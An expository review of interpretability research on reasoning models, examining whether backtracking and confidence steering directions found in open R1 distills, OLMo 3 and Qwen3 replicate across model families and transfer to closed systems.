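# Do the Mechanisms Found in Open Reasoning Models Recur Across Model Families and in Closed Systems?

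## The open reasoning models and what counts as a repeated finding

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Given a hard equation, it may write pages of algebra, backtrack from a mistake and try another method before giving a solution. Researchers call this written reasoning the trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made such models well known in 2024 and early 2025.

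DeepSeek and several other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a network. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open model, run it, and record or change what happens inside. The developers of closed systems such as the o-series and Anthropic's Claude keep the weights private, and outsiders usually cannot see the full reasoning trace either.

Three findings from open models shape much of what people now believe about how reasoning models work internally. The first is that a direction in a model's internal activity makes it backtrack, which means it leaves its current line of reasoning or answer to recheck it or try another. The second is that a few sentences in a reasoning trace largely determine the answer. The third is that reinforcement learning changes only a fraction of the weights. The first two findings came from fairly small models trained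 to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear how far they hold in other model families, let alone in closed systems. Safety claims about closed models often rest on studies of open ones, because outsiders can examine the internals of only the open ones. If a mechanism is specific to one family or training method, a safety argument based on it may not apply to the systems most people use.

### Two ways to teach a model to reason

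All of these models begin as a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then add long reasoning with two methods, which most of them combine.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts. Each example contains a question, a finished reasoning trace and an answer, written in advance by a person or another model. At every position, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the next token in the example, by minimising the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the example. If an example includes "wait, let me recheck", the model is trained to reproduce that phrase like any other, whether or not the recheck helped.

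Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs no example traces. The model makes its own attempts and a checker scores them, with an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code. DeepSeek (2025) describes the version behind R1, an algorithm called GRPO. Each training step took 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. An attempt with reward r then received an "advantage", computed against the other attempts at the same question:

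advantage = (r − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, and a cap limits the size of each update. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The checker never marks which step of the trace earned the reward.

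DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. It rewarded only correct answers and putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although DeepSeek did not reward backtracking language directly, words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent in the traces. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked only after step 8,000.

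### What an R1 distill copies

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in four stages.

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" traces. R1-Zero wrote the originals, human annotators turned some into a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more to match.
2. RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. The model from stage 2 wrote the roughly 600,000 that involve reasoning, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones.
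4. A further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards, including scores from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek chose first-person cold-start traces that contained reflection and verification. It warns that the vivid style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Researchers who study R1's "wait" are therefore studying a behavior that people partly shaped.

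DeepSeek made the R1 distills by training six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with two to three passes of about 4.3 billion tokens each. The released versions had no reinforcement learning. They were trained on the outputs of an unfinished R1, since the stage 2 checkpoint generated the reasoning traces.

This is imitation because the distill is trained only to reproduce R1's text. Training never compares its internal activity with R1's, and it gets no credit for a right answer that it reached some other way. Two networks can produce much the same text by different means. A distill might have R1's machinery for deciding when to backtrack, or it might have learned where the word "wait" tends to appear in this kind of text. The distills are competent, but their scores can't show which of these they learned. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, measured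 70.3% on the 2024 AIME for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distill, against the 79.8% that DeepSeek reports for R1.

Researchers still use the distilled models because they are much smaller than R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek also offers them as a resource for studying the mechanisms of long reasoning.

The contrast between R1 and its distills is less sharp than it looks, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes stage 3 as continuing from the stage 2 model, but DeepSeek's own training notes describe both rounds of SFT as starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If DeepSeek's notes are right, the RLVR of stage 2 influenced the final R1 only through the text the stage 2 model generated, which is also how it influenced the distills. The stage 3 model already scored 78.1% on the AIME,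 so the last round of reinforcement learning added less than two points to that score. R1-Zero is a clearer example of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

### Residual streams, steering and attention heads

All the models here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, this vector has 2,880 numbers. The model uses the vector's value after the last layer to choose the next token.

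Steering means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model writes, to raise or lower some behaviour. The vector v is usually a difference of means, calculated by averaging the residual stream h over tokens where the behaviour is about to occur and subtracting its average over tokens where it is not. Replacing h with h + αv should produce more of the behaviour when α is positive and less when it is negative. A careful study also tests a random vector of the same length as a control, since adding any large enough vector will disturb a model.

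Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and brings in information in proportion to those weights. Researchers can read the weights to see which earlier sentences a head draws on. A model can have thousands of heads. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 in each of its 64 layers. Design differences between models also affect comparisons. In gpt-oss, the heads in every other layer can attend only to the last 128 tokens, so they can't draw directly on a sentence from several pages earlier.

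### Where each model's reasoning came from

QwQ-32B comes from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card gives Qwen2.5-32B as the base and lists SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The launch post, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *QwQ-32B*, attributes the model's strength to reinforcement learning. Neither source identifies who or what wrote the SFT traces, and NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists its training data as "Unknown". This gap is awkward because QwQ-32B later generated a great many traces for others.

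The next generation, Qwen3, includes models trained in two quite different ways. Qwen (2025) put only the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, through all four stages of training. The first stage was SFT on filtered traces, with candidate responses written by QwQ-32B. The second was RLVR on just 3,995 problems, and 170 steps of it raised the 235-billion-parameter model's 2024 AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1. The third was another round of SFT, which used traces from the second-stage model to teach the models to answer with or without a trace. The fourth was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

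The smaller Qwen3 models are distills, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also notes. They trained first on text from larger Qwen3 models. Each then wrote its own responses, and training pulled its next-token probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235B model. This passes on more than R1's distills received, since the student gets the teacher's full probability distribution at each token, but the student is still imitating a teacher. A result in Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence about whether a mechanism survives when a model does its own reinforcement learning, and readers can't tell whether a paper that writes only "Qwen3" studied a distilled model.

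OpenAI has published little about how it trained gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, followed by reinforcement learning "similar" to that of o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. It describes the training material as a broad range of problems in coding, mathematics and science, but does not identify who or what wrote any example traces. OpenAI released the two finished models but no base model.

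OLMo 3 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, is at the other extreme, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data, the code and the checkpoints from every stage. Training went from SFT to direct preference optimisation (DPO) to RLVR. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

The open model families are not independent of one another, since other companies' models wrote most of the text used to fine-tune OLMo 3 Think. For SFT, QwQ-32B supplied the traces for mathematics, code, science and precise instruction following, while DeepSeek-R1 supplied those for chat, safety and some smaller sets. A third of the 2.25 million SFT examples are mathematics problems from a single collection, with traces from QwQ-32B. In the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one.

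A base model may already have been trained on text generated by other models, including reasoning traces. Late in the OLMo 3 base model's training, the team added reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two closed OpenAI models, had written on request. The tasks targeted seven skills, including backtracking. The traces o4-mini wrote on request are presumably not its own hidden traces. In a milder case, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

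| Model | Size in parameters | Base model | Training stages after the base | Who wrote the example traces | Base public? | Intermediate checkpoints public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 671B (37B active per token) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RLVR | No example traces | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B active) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT, RLVR, SFT, mixed RL | R1-Zero, with rewriting; then R1's own stage 2 checkpoint | Yes | No |
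| R1 distills | 1.5B, 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 70B | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math; Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | SFT | R1's stage 2 checkpoint | Yes | No |
| QwQ-32B | 32.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, RL | Not disclosed | Yes | No |
| Qwen3, two largest | 32B; 235B (22B active) | Own Qwen3 bases | SFT, RLVR, SFT, general RL | QwQ-32B; then the model's own earlier stage | Not for the 32B | No |
| Qwen3, smaller | 0.6B to 14B; 30B (3B active) | Own Qwen3 bases | Distillation on teacher text, then on the student's own text | Larger Qwen3 models | Yes | No |
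| gpt-oss | 20.9B (3.6B active); 116.8B (5.1B active) | Not named | RL similar to o3's | Not disclosed | No | No |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7B; 32B | OLMo 3 Base | SFT, DPO, RLVR | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1; Qwen3 models for DPO | Yes | Yes |

The largest R1 distill started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the "before" model in that case is not a base model.

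Qwen published benchmark scores for Qwen3-32B-Base but, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, has not released the model publicly. Base versions of the smaller models, such as Qwen3-8B-Base, are available. Researchers can therefore compare the distilled Qwen3 models with their bases, but they can't do the same for Qwen3-32B, which had its own reinforcement learning.

How much this matters depends on the finding. Steering a model or testing its sentences requires only the finished weights, which are available for every model in the table. Measuring how many weights reinforcement learning changes requires checkpoints from just before and just after it. Both exist for R1-Zero, which was trained from the public DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*.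 Subtracting the weights of Qwen2.5-32B from those of QwQ-32B would mix the effects of SFT with those of reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss has no public earlier checkpoint to subtract.

OLMo 3 is the best model family for studying when a mechanism appears during training. The 32B model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after RLVR. A longer RLVR run, released as OLMo 3.1 Think, raised the score to 78.1%. Researchers can run the same test on each of these checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues also released RL-Zero versions of the 7B model, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was. The checkpoints of OLMo 3 Instruct, the sister line that answers without a reasoning trace, are also open. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, downloaded in the autumn of 2026.

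### Three grades of replication

Replication here means finding the same effect with the same kind of measurement in another model. Papers and commentary use the word more loosely than that, so it helps to keep three grades apart:

- **Behaviour:** the other model does the same thing in its text.
- **Measurement:** the same measurement, made afresh in the other model, gives the same pattern.
- **Intervention:** the same change, made to the other model, has the same effect.

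In an invented example, a team gives physics problems to model A and notices that it checks its units in 40% of traces. The team takes the mean activation on tokens just before a unit check and subtracts the mean activation on other tokens. On new traces, this direction predicts 9 out of 10 unit checks. Adding it to the residual stream raises the share of traces with a unit check to 80%, and subtracting it cuts the share to 5%. Adding a random vector of the same length leaves the share unchanged.

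Now the team turns to model B, which checks its units in 35% of traces. The behaviour has replicated, but this doesn't yet show how model B works inside, since it may simply have been trained on a lot of model A's output. The team computes a new direction from model B's own activity, and it predicts unit checks about as well as before. The measurement has therefore replicated too, because model B's activity contains a readable sign that a check is coming. Then the team adds the direction, and the share stays at 35%, so the intervention has failed to replicate. Perhaps the sign is a by-product of whatever triggers the check and doesn't cause the check itself. The measurement alone was therefore not enough to support the claim that "the unit-check mechanism exists in model B."

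A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the team may have picked the wrong layer or intervened too weakly. Models differ in depth and residual stream width, so researchers can reuse a procedure across models but need to repeat the search in each one. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) do this properly in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They apply one method to OLMo 3 Think, Qwen3-32B and the 32B Qwen distill of R1. In each model, they try two positions in every layer, then test the best one on held-out answers.

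The grades also apply to findings that don't involve steering. For sentences in a trace, the intervention is to replace one and have the model finish the trace again, many times. For weights, the measurement is a count of those that did not change during training. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried the matching intervention, which is to repeat the training with those weights frozen and check whether it produces the same model.

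Outsiders can usually check only a closed model's behaviour, and they can check it only partially when the reasoning traces are hidden. Unless the developer runs experiments on the model's internals and publishes them, any claim about its mechanism is a case of transfer, meaning an inference from other models whose internals researchers could examine.

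## The backtracking direction in an R1 distill of Llama

The idea that a direction in the activations makes a reasoning model backtrack rests largely on two studies of R1 distills, both from the summer of 2025. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long trace. From these they drew up six labels for what a stretch of reasoning can do: set up the problem, deduce, add knowledge, test an example, express uncertainty, or backtrack.

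GPT-4o then labelled the sentences. In a trace about the riddle "What has cities, but no houses?" (a map), it labelled "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking and "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty. These categories are hard to tell apart, which causes some trouble later. On 100 tasks, five R1 distills averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models, and devoted a larger share of them to backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples.

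For the steering experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distill and the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen distills answered them. For each behaviour, the team averaged the residual stream over the labelled stretch and the token just before it, then subtracted the average over the full dataset to get one candidate vector per layer. They estimated how much each candidate would change the model's next-token predictions and picked the layer with the largest effect, skipping early layers where the vectors mostly resembled individual tokens. For backtracking, that was layer 12 in the Llama distill, 17 in the smaller Qwen and 29 in the larger one.

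On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector raised the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered the share. The vectors for uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge worked the same way. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, though those for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped moderately.

The intervention replicated across three models built on two base families, but all three learned to reason by imitating the same R1 traces. Venhoff and colleagues left open whether the result would hold in models trained with their own reinforcement learning, such as QwQ. They also reported that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that wasn't there.

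### Deriving the vector

A month later, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking vector. They studied only the Llama distill, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compared it with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure went like this:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories.
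2. The distill wrote a reasoning trace for each prompt.
3. GPT-4o marked which sentences in the traces were backtracking.
4. The team ran the same traces through both models and recorded the residual stream at tokens shortly before each backtracking sentence.
5. For each model separately, they computed a difference of means.

In symbols, with D for the whole set of recorded positions and D₊ for the part that GPT-4o's labels tie to backtracking:

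v = mean activation over D₊ − mean activation over D

Including D₊ in D changes the length of v but not its direction. If a share p of D belongs to D₊, then v equals (1 − p) times the difference between the means of D₊ and the rest of D. The length doesn't matter for steering because the researchers choose the steering strength separately.

One of the two new ideas in step 4 is to use tokens from before the backtracking. An average over the word "Wait" will contain a lot of information about the word itself, whereas an average over earlier tokens can only contain what was there before the model wrote it. Ward and colleagues tried many positions and found that steering worked best with tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these tokens outperformed vectors from the backtracking tokens. The most effective vectors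 came from around layer 10 of the model's 32 layers.

The early window is consistent with the vector capturing something that leads to backtracking. But a by-product can also appear early, so the causal argument depends on what happens when the vector is added back into a model.

The other idea is to take activations from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processes traces it did not write. Any resulting vector reflects something the base model computes about reasoning that is about to change course.

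### One direction, two different effects

To measure the effect of steering, Ward and colleagues counted words:

b = (number of times "wait" or "hmm" appears) / (number of words in the trace)

The base model's vector raised b in the distill about as much as the distill's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the team tried. Ward, Lin and colleagues called these results "weird" in a summary on the Alignment Forum.

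Their explanation is that the vector represents some more abstract concept in both models. The base model uses it for something else, or for nothing visible, and fine-tuning on R1's traces trained the distill to backtrack in response to it. On this account, SFT did not have to build the whole mechanism, because the mechanism's input already existed in the base model.

The cosine of 0.74 may not be specific to backtracking. It is far above the near-zero value expected for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the distill began as a copy of the base model and both processed identical text, so their vectors for many other things might also be similar. The natural comparison would be the cosine between the two models' vectors for another behavior, such as deduction, but Ward and colleagues don't report one. The steering results are better evidence.

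### Does the vector just push the word "Wait"?

The vector might produce these effects simply by making "Wait" a more likely next word. Ward and colleagues tested this explanation with the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the product is a score for each token, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the formula as

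logits at layer ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer. The result is a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The same multiplication works on a steering vector. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream to the end unless later layers cancel it. If u is the row of W_U for "Wait", adding αv directly raises the logit of "Wait" by α(u · v), ignoring a final rescaling step. In an invented example, if the strength α is 8 and u · v is 0.5, the vector adds 4 to the logit and multiplies the odds of "Wait" by about 55. Such a vector would do little besides make "Wait" more likely.

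Ward and colleagues averaged this product over every token in the vocabulary that contains "wait" or "but". For the base model's layer 10 vector, the average was not significantly above zero. Vectors from later layers scored higher, meaning they pointed more directly at these words, but they were worse at inducing backtracking.

This rules out the direct route from the vector to the word, but not an indirect one. The distill has 22 more layers after layer 10, and some of them must turn the added vector into "Wait", since the model does output the word. *PatchLens* (2026) notes more generally that information a model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. The averaging is also a little crude, because "every token that contains 'but'", taken literally, includes "button" and "distribution". Those tokens would dilute the score, although the later vectors show that the measure can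 still detect a real push.

### The controls, and the odd effect of noise

A second boring explanation is that any disturbance makes this model say "Wait". Ward and colleagues compared their vector with five other changes to the distill's activations:

- adding the overall mean activation
- adding random Gaussian noise
- amplifying the activations already there
- adding a vector from tokens labelled as deduction
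- adding a vector from tokens where the model sets up the problem

The backtracking vector raised the share of "Wait" far more than any of the comparison vectors did. The deduction and set-up vectors are the most useful comparisons because they also come from labelled stretches of reasoning. Their smaller effects show that steering with any reasoning behaviour isn't enough to produce so large an increase.

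But noise also raised the share of "Wait". The paper calls this effect "nontrivial", while the forum summary calls it small compared with the vector's. The noisy traces stayed coherent and seemed to backtrack more, though the team calls this observation anecdotal and left it for future work.

Older models did not obviously behave this way. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that random vectors about as large as its steering vectors did not seem to change the kind of text GPT-2-XL wrote. One guess is that noise makes the distill's reasoning go slightly wrong, and that R1's traces taught it to recheck reasoning that looks wrong. Nobody has tested this here. If it is right, some of the effect of any strong steering vector on "Wait" will come from the disturbance itself.

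Counting "wait" is also an imperfect way to count backtracking. When Ward and colleagues checked their keyword method against GPT-4o's labels, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking in unsteered traces, and 48% at the highest steering strength in that comparison. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had given some of the others labels such as uncertainty.

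Keyword counts also combine two uses of "wait" that *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates. One comes before a jump in the probability of the answer, while the model is still reworking the problem, and the other comes after the jump and introduces a double-check. On GPT-4o's figures, the fall from 63% to 48% would reduce the apparent increase in backtracking sentences by roughly a quarter. The exact size of the steering effect is therefore doubtful, but miscounting is unlikely to explain all of it.

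### Does the base model really not backtrack?

The claim of repurposing depends on the vector inducing backtracking in the distill and failing to do so in the base model. If it worked in both, fine-tuning might only have made an existing behaviour more common. The failure in the base model therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the success in the distill, and it is the less well supported of the two results.

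The problem is again the keywords. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small pretrained Qwen2.5 model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems, often in different words from a reasoning model's. In the paper's example, step 8 of a numbered solution is to "Reconsider" a relationship from earlier, which a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss. Similarly, if steering made base Llama more likely to write "Let me reconsider", b would not change.

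When Zhu and colleagues gave the pretrained Qwen model an R1 distill's trace, cut off just before a "wait", it produced a reflection 18.6% of the time. The base model's activations also distinguished places where reflection came next from places where it did not. This supports Ward and colleagues' main point that a base model represents something relevant before any reasoning training. But it also suggests a more mundane explanation. A trace that already contains five "Wait"s makes a sixth easy to predict, so the vector that Ward and colleagues took from base Llama could partly reflect a prediction, based on the trace, that this kind of text is about to backtrack. The early window and the logit lens make a crude version of this explanation unlikely, but they don't exclude it.

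Zhu and colleagues also steered models without reasoning training, using their own difference-of-means vector, and their results are in tension with Ward's. On the mathematics problems, the average answer grew from 1,294 tokens to 2,671 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and from 1,613 to 2,887 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Ward's base model. These results do not directly contradict Ward's, because longer answers need not contain more backtracking and a chat model has already had a good deal of fine-tuning. Still, Ward's finding that the vector does nothing in the base model should not be extended to other base models, or even to other versions of Llama, without testing.

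### How much of the mechanism is old?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) put the same Llama pair through a more demanding test in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model and a handful of steering vectors. The base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of reasoning step is due, and a vector optimised in the base model pushes the base model towards that kind of step. If fine-tuning only taught the distill when to use abilities that base Llama already had, this hybrid should do much better than the base model alone.

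The hybrid showed little or no improvement over base Llama. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, base Llama scored 45.6%, the distill 94.3% and the hybrid 44.0%. On two harder sets of mathematics problems, the hybrid recovered 1.2% of the gap on one and did slightly worse than the base on the other. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this kind of SFT installs or reworks mechanisms rather than just reusing them, and they got very different results from models trained with reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may have failed for the distills. Either way, the result is a reason not to read too much into "repurposing". Base Llama may well supply an input to backtracking, but there is no sign that it already contains most of what the distill does.

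In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the same two models. A crosscoder is a network that breaks down the activations of both models into one common list of features, so researchers can see which features the models share. Out of 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" in the distill and the 50 that most lowered it. Many features in both groups were shared with the base model. Others belonged only to the distill, and more of these were in the group that suppresses "wait". Fine-tuning therefore seems to have added features that suppress backtracking as well as features that promote it.

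Steering with different features had different effects. Some made the model start again from an earlier step, some brought up stray facts and some wrapped up the answer. Several of the features that make "wait" more likely just produced strings like "WaitWait" when steered strongly. The steered continuations mostly came from a single example problem, and Troitskii and colleagues warn that the sorting into shared and distill-only features is imperfect. More generally, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that features from a closely related method can respond to surface cues that happen to accompany reasoning. Still, a hundred features with varied effects seem more like many separate triggers than a single mechanism.

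Ward and colleagues reached the same view from their own data. They found the direction nearly everywhere in ordinary, unsteered traces, whereas a switch for backtracking should be weak most of the time and strengthen when the distill is about to change course. In a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the direction was present on tokens throughout the text, including long passages with no backtracking. They also found places where the model backtracked without it.

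That makes the direction a very poor detector of backtracking, and monitoring it would reveal almost nothing about when a model is backtracking. On average, fewer than 2% of the sentences in these traces were backtracking. If a detector went off on half of all sentences, at least 96 of every 100 alarms would be false, even if it caught every case.

A direction can predict backtracking poorly and still induce it when added to the distill's activations. Adding a large amount of it shows what the distill does when the signal is unusually strong, which may be rare in normal use. Ward and colleagues note that steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and suggest that the distill normally combines several such signals before it backtracks. They write that they "only identified one component of the backtracking mechanism" and "examined a single reasoning model", and ask readers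 to treat the result as "an existence proof for latent reasoning-related representations in base models".

"Representations" is the right word there. The ICML 2025 workshop listed the paper as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, which overstates the results. The experiments identify a shared direction and show that one model backtracks in response to it. They don't trace the mechanism, which is the series of steps from that direction to the word "Wait".

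### What the direction might stand for

Ward and colleagues write in the forum summary, "We're still not really sure what concept our steering vector represents". They looked into whether it was something like uncertainty and got no clear answer.

A good candidate came a year later from a different model. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They built it without any backtracking examples. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each try. The direction is the average activation after the rule-satisfying token minus the average before it, taken from the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule.

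On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's activations dropped along this axis right before the model backtracked. Steering towards low value made more traces backtrack, and steering towards high value made fewer backtrack. A running estimate of how well the solution is going also roughly fits Ward's result, because a base model could plausibly track it in any text about solving problems, it is present at nearly every token, and a reasoning model could learn to act on it.

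The fit between the two results suggests a link, but that link is untested. Qwen3-8B is itself a distill, and Jiang and colleagues did not study whether the axis comes from pretraining or from later training. The two vectors also cannot be compared directly, because they come from different models with different activation spaces. A direct comparison would require both vectors from the same model. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this when they compared confidence and backtracking directions in three larger models.

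## Confidence and backtracking compared in OLMo 3, Qwen3 and an R1 distill

Most steering studies build their vectors in their own way, so when two disagree, it is hard to tell whether the models differ or only the methods. Cheng and colleagues apply one procedure to three models of about the same size: OLMo 3 32B Think, Qwen3-32B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distill of R1. Only the first two had reinforcement learning of their own. This comparison is the closest yet to a controlled test of whether the steering results from R1 distills hold in other models.

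### Many proposals, one answer

The study looks at answer proposals, which are sentences in the trace that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly finish within a couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Let me make sure 12 is correct" and "Maybe it's 12" do not. A language model picked out the proposals, and about 89% of its picks matched the researchers' labels on 60 OLMo traces.

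Each model made four attempts at up to 200 questions from each of five sets: AIME 2026, GSM8K, the harder mathematics set OMEGA-500, and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). Among the attempts that reached an answer, 84% of OLMo's, 89% of Qwen3's and 88% of the distill's contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer an average of 8.6, 6.0 and 4.7 times respectively. The next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar 52 to 62% of the time after a proposal that was not the last, and less than 2% of the time after the last one.

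So much of the backtracking is rechecking an answer that never changes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) had already found that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, could often predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, and could be used to stop the trace early. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know why a model stops at its ninth proposal and not its first.

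### Two directions for one decision

Their guess was that a model stops once it is confident enough. To measure confidence, they cut the trace after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The stated confidence c is the average digit, weighted by the probability p(k) that the model gives to each digit k:

c = Σ k · p(k), for k = 0 to 9

They split the proposals at the median value of c, sampled 100 from each half, and took a difference of means:

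v_conf = mean h over high-confidence proposals − mean h over low-confidence proposals

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the added words. The second direction needs no question about confidence:

v_commit = mean h over final proposals − mean h over earlier proposals

This time h comes from the last token of the proposal itself. The commitment direction is derived more like the original backtracking vector, since it comes from examples of the behaviour. The confidence direction comes from the model's statements about its answers, without backtracking labels.

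The team computed both vectors separately for each set of questions, then tested the best ones on 500 other proposals, about half of them final. A steering strength of 1 means the vector is as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer, which is a large intervention. They applied each vector only at the last token of the proposal and measured the change in the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word.

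| Model | Direction | Best layer | Backtracking probability, vector added | Backtracking probability, vector subtracted | Stated confidence, added | Stated confidence, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Confidence | 23 | −22 points | +36 points | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| OLMo 3 | Commitment | 43 | −30 points | +26 points | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 47 | −22 points | +42 points | +1.0 | −3.3 |
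| Qwen3 | Commitment | 51 | −24 points | +40 points | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| R1 distill | Confidence | 46 | −34 points | +40 points | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| R1 distill | Commitment | 46 | −38 points | +43 points | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The layers are those for the backtracking test. For stated confidence, the team chose the best layer separately.

### What recurs in all three models

Adding the confidence vector made backtracking less likely in every model, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely. Its effect was about as large as the commitment vector's, which had the advantage of being built directly from final and earlier proposals. By the three-grade standard, the intervention has replicated in models from three developers and with two kinds of training.

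The comparison doesn't include a random vector of the same length, which is a real gap at this strength. But in all three models, adding the vector and subtracting it shift backtracking in opposite directions. A mere disturbance should shift it the same way in both cases, so noise would not easily produce this result.

The transfer runs only one way, since the commitment vector barely moved stated confidence. The models usually start near the top of the confidence scale and have little room to rise, which is mostly why the commitment vector's positive effects compare fairly well with the confidence vector's. For proposals that started with low confidence, adding the confidence vector raised stated confidence by more than 2 points, while the commitment vector moved it by less than 1.

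The two directions are also nearly orthogonal. In the layers around the best one, their cosine similarity averaged 0.03 and never exceeded 0.12. Each of these models has at least two backtracking directions, so it is misleading to talk about "the" backtracking direction of a model.

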